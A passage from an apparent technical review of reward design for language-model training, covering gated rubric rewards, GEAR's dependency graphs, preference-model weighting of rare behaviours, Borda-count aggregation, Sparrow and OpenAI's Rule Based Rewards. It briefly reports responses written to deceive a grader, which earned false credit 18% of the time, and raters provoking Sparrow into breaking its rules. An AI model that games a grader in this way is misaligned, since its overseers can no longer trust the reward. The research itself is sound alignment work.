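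The kind of rule may explain part of the pattern. Many medical rules give credit for mentioning something, while science rules typically require a derivation. In the edit test for science, naming an item left the reward unchanged in 195 of 300 cases. The model could still gain points by adding correct material that no rule required, so its answers became less focused. Grouping the science rules without rewording them recovered only about 3 points, while ProRubric's rewritten groups recovered 7.5. In science, the wording of the rules therefore mattered at least as much as how their scores were added up.

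Users sometimes want a complete answer. On ResearchQA, a test of answers to scholarly questions, the weighted sum scored 62.9 and ProRubric scored 61.1, because ProRubric's answers left out some of the less common cases.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro applied the physicians' criteria to the trained models' answers, which no clinician assessed. On an earlier set of responses, its agreement with physicians was 0.62, on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.65 for the average physician. On criteria about complex responses, the model scored 0.45 and physicians 0.57. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had also written ProRubric's groups, but in the one run where another model regenerated them, appropriateness fell by less than two points.

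### Gates on essential rules

ProRubric treats all the rules in a group alike. A gate instead withholds the reward only when the response fails particular rules. Liu and colleagues used a small gate when they let only correct answers earn the length point.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, apply a gate to whole rubrics. They work at Huawei and train models that answer questions about images. Each rule is either essential or additional and has a weight from 1 to 3. The reward is

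$$R=m_{\text{content}}\; m_{\text{format}}\sum_k w_k s_k,$$

where both masks are 0 or 1. The content mask is 0 if any essential rule scores below 0.5, or if two or more essential rules get only partial credit. The format mask is 0 if the response repeats itself endlessly or mixes languages. In the running example, with only the heavy rule marked essential, a response that meets all ten light rules without it would score 0. One with the heavy rule and four light rules would still score 9.

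The method also stretches each rule's scores within a group of responses so that small differences count. This could have undermined the gate, because if every response failed an essential rule, ordinary stretching would give the best of them full credit. Yu and colleagues prevent this by keeping scores from crossing the pass mark when the whole group is on one side of it.

They compared their method with training only on whether the final answer was correct, using three collections of training questions. With their method, the average score over 15 benchmarks rose from 76.4 to 77.7, from 76.4 to 78.1 and from 77.4 to 78.2. They did not test the method without the gate, so these gains could come from the rubrics, the more careful grading or the stretched scores rather than the gate.

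A gate makes grading errors on the essential rule more serious, because a single error wrongly grants or withholds the points from all the other rules. Yu and colleagues' grader agreed with the reference labels on 95.0% of individual rules, but got every rule right on only 87.3% of responses. When they wrote responses designed to deceive it, it wrongly gave credit 18.0% of the time.

### Credit that depends on other rules

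Sometimes one rule makes sense only if another holds. A response shouldn't earn much for using evidence if the evidence is wrong, for instance. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, represent these relationships as a graph in which a rule's parents are the rules it depends on. Their method, GEAR, reduces the credit for a rule when its parents fail:

$$q_k=s_k\prod_{j\in \mathrm{Pa}(k)}\big(q_j+(1-q_j)\lambda_{jk}\big).$$

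Here $s_k$ is the grader's score for rule $k$, $q_k$ is the adjusted score and $\mathrm{Pa}(k)$ is the set of the rule's parents. The number $\lambda_{jk}$ is the share of credit that remains if parent $j$ fails completely. It is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one and 0 if the rule applies only when the parent holds. Suppose a rule scores 0.9 and its only parent, a strong prerequisite, scores 0.1. The adjusted score is 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 0.25. GEAR then puts the adjusted scores into the usual weighted sum.

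Lv and colleagues trained two models with GRPO and tested them on medical conversations, writing and legal reasoning. The hard gate in the table uses the same graph but removes all credit when a parent fails. The scores are averages over the three benchmarks and three runs.

| Model | Weighted sum | Hard gate | GEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.4 | 64.0 | 72.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.6 | 64.1 | 73.9 |

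The hard gate did worse than the plain sum. Lv and colleagues suggest that it discarded valid partial credit when the grader was uncertain. In 300 human-labelled cases, it kept only 23% of the credit for rules whose prerequisites the response had met, compared with 65% for GEAR. The graph's structure also mattered. On the medical benchmark with Qwen2.5-7B, GEAR scored 62.9, but only 55.8 when the graph's connections were randomly rearranged, slightly below the weighted sum's 56.7.

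Writing the same conditions into each rule's text and adding up the scores as usual achieved about half of GEAR's improvement. Developers who can't change their reward formula could try this first. People compared 250 pairs of responses and preferred GEAR's to the weighted sum's in 73% of the pairs that weren't ties. However, they judged how well the responses fit the rubric, not whether their facts were right.

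A dependency graph shows which rules depend on which, but not how important they are. In the running example, keeping to a length limit doesn't depend on stating how sure the model is, so an accurate graph wouldn't connect those two rules, and the light rule could still compensate for the heavy one. To prevent this, the developer would have to add connections that reflect priority, which amounts to building a softer gate.

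### Required minimums and diminishing returns

A developer can also require a minimum level of the major behaviour. In the running example, training could maximise the points from the light rules while requiring at least 90% of responses to meet the heavy rule. The usual way to solve such a problem is to look for a policy and a multiplier $\mu\ge 0$ in

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{\mu\ge 0}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{k\in\text{light}}w_k s_k\Big]+\mu\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[s_{\text{heavy}}]-0.9\big).$$

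At any moment this objective is a weighted sum in which the heavy rule has weight $\mu$. That weight rises while fewer than 90% of responses meet the rule and falls when more than 90% do, so no fixed number of points from light rules can make up for a policy that misses the target. But a single response can still make up for breaking the heavy rule by scoring well on light ones, and the policy could fail the heavy rule on the hardest 10% of prompts, where it may matter most. GRPO also caps the advantage of a rare success, which limits the effect of increasing $\mu$.

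Setting the minimum is also difficult. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues note in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) that an earlier constrained method by Moskovitz and colleagues needed ground-truth evaluations to find the right thresholds.

Wang and colleagues' own solution makes further improvement on an already good quality worth less. They train a separate preference model for each quality and combine the scores $r_i$ as

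$$u(x,y)=\sum_i \log\sigma\big(r_i(x,y)-r_i^{\text{ref}}(x)\big),$$

where $r_i^{\text{ref}}$ is the score of a response that counts as good enough for that prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, $\sigma(r_i-r_i^{\text{ref}})$ is the probability that a judge prefers the response to this reference. If the judgements on different qualities are independent, adding the logarithms is the same as multiplying the probabilities. The sum is then the logarithm of the probability that the response is good enough on every quality.

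Suppose one response scores 4 and −2 relative to the references and another scores 1 on both. Their plain sums are both 2. With the log-sigmoid formula, the first gets −0.02 − 2.13 = −2.15 and the second gets −0.31 − 0.31 = −0.63. With a drift penalty of strength 1, the optimal policy would then multiply the probability of the balanced response relative to the other by about 4.6, whereas the plain sum would leave that ratio unchanged. A slight improvement to the score of −2 also raises the log-sigmoid reward about 49 times as much as the same improvement to the score of 4.

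Wang and colleagues tested the formula by training a small PaLM 2 model to be helpful and harmless. They counted a response as a success if it beat the starting model's median on both qualities. The log-sigmoid sum did better than the best plain weighted sum at every level of drift from the starting model. It also did better when they generated up to 191 responses and picked the one with the highest combined score. This procedure doesn't change the model, so the result is good evidence that the formula itself helps. The reference scores were essential in the one test that removed them. When Wang and colleagues trained for helpfulness alone and replaced the references with zero, the results were worse than with the untransformed score.

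Wang and colleagues' formula limits compensation only when graders or preference models score degrees of success rather than giving yes-or-no verdicts. If a rule can score only 0 or 1, its transformed score also has just two possible values, so the total is still a weighted sum.

### Rewards that developers describe

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a reward that balances safety and usefulness, with the aim that a model helps as much as it safely can instead of only deciding whether to refuse. According to the conclusion, the reward penalises unsafe output in proportion to its severity and gives credit for both direct and indirect help. This could mean that the reward subtracts a penalty, in which case enough helpfulness could make up for a mild violation. It could also mean that the reward multiplies the safety and helpfulness scores, in which case a response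 with a safety score of zero would earn nothing. The description therefore doesn't establish that OpenAI uses a non-additive reward.

Mehta and Chen's reward for Nemotron 3.5 Super is partly non-additive because it includes a bonus for meeting every rule. That bonus would hardly ever apply at the start of the running example, where only about one response in 100,000 meets all eleven rules.

### The price of a gate

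The table applies four rewards to the running example. Its growth figures are for a small first update, without division by the group's standard deviation.

| Reward | Score for ten light rules only | Score for heavy rule and four light | Growth of heavy rule | Growth of a light rule | Groups of eight with equal rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 10 | 9 | 0.05 | 0.25 | Almost none |
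| Light points cut to a fifth without the heavy rule | 2 | 9 | 0.09 | 0.05 | Almost none |
| No points without the heavy rule | 0 | 9 | 0.10 | 0.0025 | 92% |
| No points unless all eleven rules are met | 0 | 0 | Below 0.001 | Below 0.001 | Over 99.9% |

By this calculation, a full gate doubles the heavy rule's growth and makes it 40 times as fast as a light rule's. But in about 92% of groups, no response meets the heavy rule, so all eight responses score zero and the policy learns nothing from them. The developer still pays to generate and grade them. With the weighted sum, the policy would at least have learned the light rules from those groups.

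GRPO's usual normalisation removes most of this benefit, because a full gate then helps the heavy rule only as much as an unlimited weight would. The model also stops improving on the light rules, because the seven failures all score zero whatever else they do. The light rules can only separate responses that pass the heavy rule, and only about three groups in 1,000 contain two or more of those.

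Normalisation also weakens the softer gate in the second row. When no response in a group meets the heavy rule, all the light points shrink to a fifth. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels this scaling, so the advantages are the same as with the plain sum. The softer gate therefore changes training only in the 8% of groups where at least one response meets the heavy rule.

A gate is more useful when rules conflict. If a response meets the heavy rule but fails every light one, the plain sum gives it no advantage over an average response. With a full gate, it scores 5 and responses that miss the heavy rule score 0, so training can reinforce it. Groups in which every response scores 0 also become rarer quickly as the behaviour becomes more common. If 10% of responses meet the heavy rule, 43% of groups of eight contain none that do, and at 25% this falls to one group in ten. A developer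 could start with a plain sum or with example responses to imitate, then introduce the gate once the behaviour appears regularly. None of these gating experiments tested such a schedule.

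## What does a preference model learn about a rarely seen behaviour?

Gates and required minimums only work if the developer states which rule has priority. A preference model learns a rule's weight from comparisons, so nobody has to decide that the rule deserves a weight of 5. The learned weight depends on how much evidence about the rule the comparisons contain.

### How comparisons determine weights

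A comparison records which response was preferred but not why. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the training objective uses only this preference label, so the model has to infer what mattered from patterns across many similar comparisons.

Suppose the preference model's score is itself a weighted sum, $r=\sum_k v_k s_k$, with weights $v_k$ that it learns. If two responses differ only on rule $k$, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the one that meets the rule a probability of $\sigma(v_k)$ of winning. The best-fitting weight is therefore

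$$v_k=\log\frac{q_k}{1-q_k},$$

where $q_k$ is the share of such pairs in which the response that meets the rule wins. A rule that wins 60% of these pairs gets a weight of 0.41. One that wins 90% gets 2.20, more than five times as much. With enough data, a rule's weight depends on how reliably it decides comparisons.

A mistake about a behaviour adds less to the training loss when that behaviour decides fewer comparisons. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that Bradley–Terry training minimises the average KL divergence between the raters' preferences and the model's, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. An error that affects 2% of the pairs therefore adds a fiftieth as much to the loss as the same error on every pair.

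Two random responses differ on rule $k$ with probability $2p_k(1-p_k)$, which is twice the variance of the rule's score. So the small variance that limits the heavy rule's influence in a weighted sum also means that few random pairs differ on that rule.

Pukdee and colleagues also show that if some Bradley–Terry score fits the raters' preferences, the best-fitting model recovers those preferences on every kind of pair in the data, however rare. With unlimited comparisons and a flexible enough model, a starting rate of 1% would be no obstacle, but real datasets and training time are limited.

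### 198 pairs in 10,000

In the running example, about 198 in 10,000 random pairs differ on the heavy rule (2 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 1.98%), while about 5,000 differ on any given light rule. Suppose that when only one response meets the heavy rule by stating how sure the model is, the raters always choose it. Otherwise, they choose the response that meets more light rules and toss a coin if there is a tie.

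A preference model that learned all of this would agree with the raters on 91.4% of new pairs. A model that counted light rules and ignored the heavy one would agree on 90.4%, because it would still be right about half the time on the 1.98% of pairs where the heavy rule matters. On a test set of 1,000 pairs, sampling error is about one point, so a developer could easily miss the difference. The failure would be obvious if the developer measured accuracy separately on pairs that differ on the heavy rule, but a test set of that size would contain only about 20 such pairs.

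The heavy rule's weight also grows slowly at first. If all the learned weights begin at zero, the first gradient step raises each light rule's weight nearly nine times as much as the heavy rule's. The heavy rule's weight keeps growing after that, because the raters never choose against it, but training may stop before it has caught up.

If the labels come from the original weighted sum instead of from raters, the preference model can at best reproduce the sum's ranking. In that ranking, a response that satisfies ten light rules still beats one that satisfies the heavy rule and four light ones. Raters who treat the heavy rule as decisive would choose the second response, so their comparisons contain a priority that the sum lacks.

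Random pairs contain very little evidence of that priority. With a weight of 5, the sum favours the response that meets the heavy rule unless it meets at least five fewer light rules than the other response. Such a gap occurs in about 2% of the 198 pairs, so only about four comparisons in 10,000 can distinguish a decisive rule from one worth five points. In three of those four, the sum is tied.

### Choosing which pairs to compare

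A developer can include more pairs that differ on the heavily weighted rule. The table shows how much agreement with the raters a model would lose by ignoring the rule, if the test pairs have the same mix as the training pairs.

| Pairs that differ on the heavy rule | Number in 10,000 | Agreement lost by ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.98% (random pairs) | 198 | 1 point |
| 10% | 1,000 | 5 points |
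| 50% | 5,000 | 25 points |

If a Bradley–Terry score can fit the raters' choices, adding pairs that include the rare behaviour doesn't bias the result, because it changes how often each kind of pair appears but not which response raters prefer. Many of the added pairs should set the heavy rule against five or more light rules. Otherwise the comparisons show that the heavy rule matters, but not that it outweighs several light rules together.

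Finding the pairs by random sampling takes a lot of work. At a rate of 1%, collecting 5,000 responses that meet the heavy rule takes about 500,000 samples, and a person or a grader has to recognise them. It is easier to write them deliberately, for instance by having a model add a statement of confidence to an existing response. Pukdee and colleagues warn against this kind of editing. The Bradley–Terry formula is appropriate when the winner and the loser are generated independently for a given prompt, and a winner made by editing the loser isn't independent of it. Pairs can also be too easy. According to the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), if every rejected response is obviously bad, a model may learn a preference for format but not for subtle truthfulness.

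The comparisons should also cover the responses that the preference model will judge later. Pukdee and colleagues call their measure of this coverage connectivity. For a single rule, it amounts to the share of training pairs that differ on the rule, divided by the variance of the rule's score among the later responses. While 1% of responses meet the heavy rule, this ratio is 2, the same as for a light rule. If reinforcement learning raises compliance to 50%, the ratio falls to about 0.08, because half of all random pairs of later responses would differ on the rule, compared with only one in fifty training pairs.

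An experiment on real data fits this account. Pukdee and colleagues trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them on UltraFeedback, which covers general instruction following. The models trained on the two safety-focused datasets ranked 74.0% and 74.8% of the test pairs correctly. The model trained on SHP, whose pairs had much higher connectivity to the test set, ranked 78.4% correctly even though its scores separated responses less widely. Training on UltraFeedback itself gave 82.2%. Four datasets are too few to establish a general relationship, and they also differ in other ways.

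Several recent methods address related problems by selecting or reweighting comparisons. *PAFO* (2026) notes that a reward model trained on mixed data tends to learn the preferences of the majority group of users, and continues training it on comparisons from a minority group. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) estimates how giving each training pair more weight would change the model's errors on a benchmark, then chooses weights that make the model rely less on surface cues. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) keeps only the minority-group comparisons that disagree with a general reward model. None of the three addresses a rare behaviour that every rater values.

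Filtering by disagreement would help only partly in the running example. If the existing model ignores the heavy rule, it disagrees with the raters on about 960 of 10,000 random pairs. About 100 of these differ on the heavy rule, so filtering raises the share of such pairs from 2% to 10%. In the other 860 or so, both responses meet the same number of light rules and the choice between them is random. In the 100 pairs that differ on the heavy rule, the winner never meets more light rules than the loser, so a model trained only on the filtered data could learn that light rules are undesirable.

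Even if a preference model learned the raters' priority, the heavy rule would spread slowly at first. To outrank all ten light rules together, the heavy rule needs a learned weight at least 11 times that of a light rule. At 11 times the weight, its first-step growth in the policy would be 11 × 0.0099, or about 0.11, which is less than half of a light rule's 0.25.

### Does high entropy mean unreliable?

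A rule can also get a low weight because its scores are unreliable. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy*, examined this with ten safety rules, such as respecting privacy and not encouraging violence. A language model scored both responses in about 70,000 pairs on each rule, from 0 to 1. For each rule they calculated the entropy of its scores,

$$H_k=-\sum_{z}P(s_k=z)\log P(s_k=z),$$

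which is highest when all possible scores are equally common. Rules with higher entropy agreed less often with people's preferences, with a correlation of −0.93 across the ten rules. The correlation was −0.89 with twenty rules and a smaller grader. The method they built on this finding, ENCORE, adds up the rule scores with weights proportional to $e^{-H_k/2}$.

They also give a theorem to explain why high-entropy rules deserve little weight. When a Bradley–Terry model learns the weights of a sum, the gradient for rule $k$ is

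$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_k}=\sum_i D_i\,\big[s_k(A_i)-s_k(B_i)\big],$$

where $A_i$ and $B_i$ are the responses in pair $i$. The factor $D_i$ lies between −1 and 1 and is largest in size when the current total favours the wrong response. Suppose the rule's score differences average zero whichever response is correct, and are independent of $D_i$. The positive and negative terms then nearly cancel, and a weight that starts near zero stays there.

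The theorem applies to "maximally entropic" rules, which Li and colleagues define as rules that don't rate correct responses higher than incorrect ones. This defines unreliability, not how varied the scores are. A yes-or-no rule that half of all responses meet has the highest possible entropy, yet it predicts every comparison correctly if the preferred response always meets it and the rejected one never does. *ENCORE* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the published version, adds a remark that extends the argument to partly noisy rules, but there too the noise reduces the weight. The link between entropy and unreliability is therefore an empirical finding about these safety rules and graders.

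A rare, reliable rule has a small gradient because few pairs contribute to it, not because the contributions cancel. In the running example, the heavy rule's score difference is zero in 98% of pairs, but the other 2% all push the weight in the same direction, so more data and training help.

ENCORE's formula would give the heavy rule about 1.4 times the weight of a light rule, because the heavy rule's scores have an entropy of 0.06, compared with 0.69 for a light rule's. For yes-or-no rules, the formula allows a ratio of at most $\sqrt2$, so it could never produce the developer's ratio of 5 to 1. A rule that every response fails would get slightly more weight than the heavy rule, although such a rule can't distinguish between any two responses. Li and colleagues consider constant scores unlikely with a capable grader, but a rare behaviour produces nearly constant scores even when the grader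 is perfect.

The results on the safety tasks of RewardBench, a test of how often a reward model ranks the better response first, were as follows:

| Reward model, based on Llama 3.1 8B | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| One overall score, trained on comparisons | 82.7% |
| Rule scores with equal weights | 85.5% |
| Rule scores weighted by a trained network | 86.0% |
| Rule scores weighted by ENCORE | 88.5% |

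Most of ENCORE's gain over equal weights came from one of the five tasks, Do Not Answer, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%. The models with separate rule scores also learned from the 70-billion-parameter grader's ratings, which the overall preference model did not use, so the table doesn't show that summing rule scores works better in general. Results with a second base model are less trustworthy because ENCORE's five task scores are identical to those of a different experiment in the 2025 version, yet the reported averages differ (83.1% and 87.3%).

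### Measuring what a preference model rewards

A developer can check directly how much a trained preference model values a behaviour. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, did this for a small open-source reward model from OpenAssistant, using 160,800 pairs from Anthropic's public dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 Turbo labelled each response for 19 features, including harmlessness, eloquence and positive tone. The researchers then fitted

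$$r(x,y)=\alpha_x+\sum_f \beta_f\, f(x,y)+\text{error},$$

where $f(x,y)$ is 1 if the response has the feature and $\alpha_x$ absorbs differences between prompts. The coefficient $\beta_f$, which they call the feature imprint, estimates how many points the feature adds when the others stay the same.

Before training on this dataset, the reward model scored harmless responses 0.85 points lower than harmful ones. Afterwards it scored them 2.09 points higher, on a scale from about −8.5 to 6.2. The imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. A reward model can therefore learn an intended value strongly from comparisons, at least when that value appears throughout the data.

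After training, the reward model still scored the rejected response higher in 26% of the pairs. In 8% of all pairs, it ranked the responses correctly before training and incorrectly afterwards. Some of these failures may come from errors in the human labels. Where the reward model was wrong both before and after training, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human choice only 34% of the time, compared with 86% where the reward model was right both times.

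GPT-4 Turbo's labels for helpfulness and harmlessness favoured neither response in 73% of the 160,800 comparisons, so only about 43,000 clearly separated the two responses on the values the dataset was meant to teach. Even for common values, a dataset can contain far fewer decisive comparisons than its size suggests.

Revel and colleagues also rewrote 1% of the pairs in a different style while trying to keep their meaning. The reward model's agreement with the human choices fell from 74% to 71%, and the odds of a new error were 13% higher when the preferred response became less positive in tone. This suggests that the model sometimes relied on tone instead of substance.

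In the running example, a developer could add "states how sure the model is" to the list of features and check whether its imprint outweighs those of several lightly weighted rules. With random responses, 10,000 labels would include only about 100 examples of the behaviour, so the estimate would be imprecise. The imprint is also a correlation, and it depends on the labeller, since different language models disagreed on some of the features.

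### When raters apply different criteria

So far the raters have all had the same priorities. In practice, one may insist on a statement of confidence while another finds it irritating, and the preference model usually isn't told which rater made a choice. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information hidden context. They prove that Bradley–Terry training combines the raters' preferences by a voting rule called the Borda count. A response's Borda count is its average probability of beating the other responses:

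$$BC(a)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal A|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal A}P(a\succ b).$$

The preference model ranks responses by their Borda counts. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent pairs and a model that can assign any score to any response, so more data would not remove the effect.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) has an example with five voters and three colours that can also be applied to responses. Response A states how sure the model is. Response B doesn't, but it is better written, and response C is a worse version of B. Three raters insist on the statement of confidence and rank the responses A, B, C. The other two dislike it and rank them B, C, A.

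| Response | Votes against A | Votes against B | Votes against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| B | 2 | – | 5 | 7 |
| C | 2 | 0 | – | 2 |

Response B comes first, although a majority prefers A to every other response. B leads because it beats C, and that comparison has nothing to do with the heavy rule. Without C, A would beat B by three votes to two.

Rarity makes this worse. Suppose that 60% of raters insist on the statement, 40% would rather not have it, and everyone ranks the responses without it the same way. If only 1% of responses include it, nearly all comparisons are between responses that lack it. A response with the statement has a Borda count of about 0.6. Any response without it that beats more than about 60% of its rivals ranks higher, even though most raters would choose the one with the statement if they saw the two together. Collecting more random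 pairs doesn't change this ranking, but a different mix of responses would. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) derives the same kind of ranking for Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. There, the ranking averages over whichever alternative responses the developer samples.

Comparisons also don't record how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a college-admissions assistant whose users mostly have high incomes. These users slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, so training makes the assistant mention it less, which greatly harms the few who need it. Similarly, suppose 30% of raters value a behaviour at +10 and 70% at −1. Its average value is +2.3, but it loses 70% of comparisons between otherwise equal responses and gets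 a learned weight of about −0.85. A developer who gave it a positive weight in a sum would be closer to the average.

Provably, no method can always recover average values from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. Preference learning does rank responses correctly when the hidden differences act like random noise that affects all responses equally, but disagreement about one particular behaviour doesn't meet that condition.

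### Evidence and replies

Siththaranjan and colleagues used Anthropic's dataset to test the effect of mixed criteria. Raters had judged half of its comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. The researchers trained preference models on each half and on both, then measured how often each model preferred a harmful response to a safe one on prompts designed to get around safety training.

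| Training data | Preferred the harmful response | Correct on helpfulness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Harmlessness labels made up half of the combined data, so the behaviour was not rare. The combined model still ranked the harmful response first on a quarter of these prompts. The researchers then trained a model that predicts a range of possible scores for each response, and ranked responses by a score near the bottom of that range. This lowered the rate to 13.4%, with 66.2% accuracy on helpfulness. This pessimistic ranking suits a behaviour whose absence some raters consider unacceptable, but it could also suppress a desirable behaviour that raters disagree about. The experiment tested only preference models, not policies trained with them.

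Later theoretical work is divided on how serious the voting problem is. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a policy fully optimised against a learned reward can miss a response that a majority prefers to each of the others. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Xiao and colleagues that the majority's choices prevail when a single rater labels each comparison, which is a common way to collect data. But the majority for each pair is then just that one rater's choice. A large preference model also pools similar comparisons from different raters, so it may behave as if several people had voted on the same pair.

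Dai and Fleisig raised another objection in 2024, which *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) discusses. Unlike candidates in an election, responses are extremely numerous, resemble one another, and come from a policy that changes as developers collect more data. The three-response example therefore illustrates a mechanism but doesn't predict how often it will occur.

Similarity between responses can also do harm, because the model scores them by features they share. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a proof by Ge and colleagues that if the reward must be a weighted sum of fixed features, standard training can rank one response above another that every rater prefers. This could affect a heavily weighted rule if the preference model has no feature that separates the behaviour it covers from, say, general hedging.

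How much is lost also depends on how consistent the raters are. If they choose more randomly when two responses are nearly equal, their choices reveal something about how strongly they feel. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) bounds the loss with a number $\beta$, unrelated to the drift penalty, that measures how closely choices follow differences in value. The best possible average value is at most

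$$\left(\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}\right)^2$$

times that of the response with the highest Borda count. At $\beta$ = 1 this is 1.17, so the winner keeps at least 85% of the best average value. At $\beta$ = 5 the guarantee falls to about 16%. These are worst cases, and typical losses could be much smaller.

Developers could also collect comparisons of three responses instead of two, which *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) argues for when the differences between raters are unobserved. A simpler remedy is to tell raters to reward a feature that the developer knows to be valuable, though *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) calls this ad hoc. If every rater followed such an instruction, the heavy rule would decide every comparison in which the two responses differed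 on it. They would still differ on it in only 198 of 10,000 random pairs, which is one reason to add explicit rule scores to a learned preference score, as OpenAI did with its Rule Based Rewards.

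## What happened when rule scores and learned preferences were combined?

DeepMind combined the two kinds of reward two years before OpenAI did. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes Sparrow, a dialogue agent that answers factual questions and can search the web for evidence. The researchers wrote 23 rules for it, such as not making threats and not offering financial advice.

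### Sparrow's two reward models

The starting model, Chinchilla 70B with a prompt, rarely wrote harmful text unless a user provoked it, so ordinary conversations would have contained few violations to learn from. The researchers showed raters one rule at a time and asked them to steer the conversation to make the model break it. The raters then recorded whether it had. The researchers trained a rule model on these labels to estimate the probability that a conversation breaks a given rule. They trained a separate preference model on comparisons in which raters picked the best of several replies.

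Sparrow used both models to choose among eight candidate replies. With $r$ for the preference score, $\bar r$ for its average and $f_i$ for the estimated probability that the reply follows rule $i$, the combined score is

$$\sigma(r-\bar r)\,\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{n} f_i\Big)^{1/n}.$$

Taking the $n$th root makes the formula much more lenient than a plain product. If all 23 rules enter the formula, a reply that scores 0.95 on every rule has a rule factor of 0.95. Scoring 0.05 on one rule lowers the factor only to 0.84, and a slightly better preference score can make up for this drop. If raters would choose the violating reply over an average one 57% of the time, it ties with an average reply that follows every rule.

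In reinforcement learning, Glaese and colleagues added the two signals instead. The rule reward was the mean over all rules, so each rule had 1/23 of the weight. They divided each signal by its own running standard deviation before adding them, much as GDPO later did for separate rewards within a group. This can penalize a rare violation heavily. If one reply in twenty clearly broke one rule and the others broke none, a violation would lower the rule reward by about 4.6 standard deviations, however many rules there were. A reply would need an exceptional preference score to compensate.

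To separate the effects, the researchers trained versions without web search or reranking. Training on the preference model alone made raters choose the replies more often but made the agent break more rules. Adding the rule reward reduced violations, and so did including training prompts from conversations designed to provoke them. The version with both broke the fewest rules, and raters still clearly preferred it to the prompted starting model.

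When raters targeted a rule, the final agent, with reranking, broke it in 8% of conversations. However, training didn't help with the rules on stereotypes, insults, microaggressions, or medical and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues had collected less data on these rules, partly to protect the raters. They also suspected that raters who had never worked with the rules sometimes preferred replies that broke them. If so, the preference model would have rewarded some violations.

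The researchers provoked failures that Sparrow seldom produced in ordinary use, so that there would be enough examples to learn from. They did this both when collecting labels and when training the policy. A desirable behaviour that the policy rarely produces poses the same statistical problem, but Sparrow's results don't show whether the same approach would solve it.

### Fitting the weights to a ranking

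Sparrow gave every rule the same weight. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) chose weights to make the combined reward rank example responses correctly. They wanted a model that refuses unsafe requests briefly and politely but answers safe ones, including those that only sound dangerous.

They broke these requirements down into yes-or-no statements called propositions, such as "contains a short apology" and "criticises the user". A language model estimates the probability that each proposition is true of a response. It also estimates how likely the response is to belong to each of five classes, from ideal to disallowed, which depend on combinations of propositions. These probabilities are the features $\phi_i$ in the total reward:

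$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)+\sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(x,y).$$

Here $r$ comes from a preference model trained only on helpfulness comparisons. There were 18 to 23 features, depending on whether the right response was a plain refusal, a sympathetic refusal (for users at risk of self-harm) or an answer.

To fit the weights, the researchers had a model write four responses to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request the model should refuse, these were an ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and a response with the forbidden content. The propositions determined the correct ranking. For every pair in which response $A$ should rank above response $B$, the loss is

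$$\max\big(0,\;1+R(x,B)-R(x,A)\big).$$

Suppose a user asks for malicious code. Response $A$ refuses and response $B$ supplies the code. The preference model, which values only helpfulness, gives $A$ a score of 0.5 and $B$ a score of 2. If the only feature is "refuses", with weight $w$, then $A$ has a total of $0.5+w$ and $B$ stays at 2. The loss is $\max(0,\,2.5-w)$:

| Weight on "refuses" | Reward for the refusal | Reward for the code | Loss |
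|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2.5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

The loss increases the weight until the refusal scores one point higher than the wrong response, then stops. The weight therefore depends on how strongly the preference model favours the wrong response. A developer setting weights by hand would have to guess how strong that preference is.

The same procedure would work for the running example. Suppose the light rules keep their weight of 1 and the preference model scores all responses equally. If the developer ranks a response that meets only the heavy rule above one that meets only the ten light rules, the loss reaches zero when the heavy rule's weight is 11. Fitting sets this weight, so the developer doesn't need to choose it. A model can write both responses, so the developer doesn't need to wait for such a pair to turn up by chance.

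This method combines the two approaches. The developer still writes the rules and the reward is a weighted sum, but the weights are learned from rankings. It needs far less data than a full preference model. About 300 prompts for each type of response were enough for a low error rate, and the fitting took a couple of minutes on a laptop. People labelled only 518 responses, which the researchers used to improve the grader's instructions.

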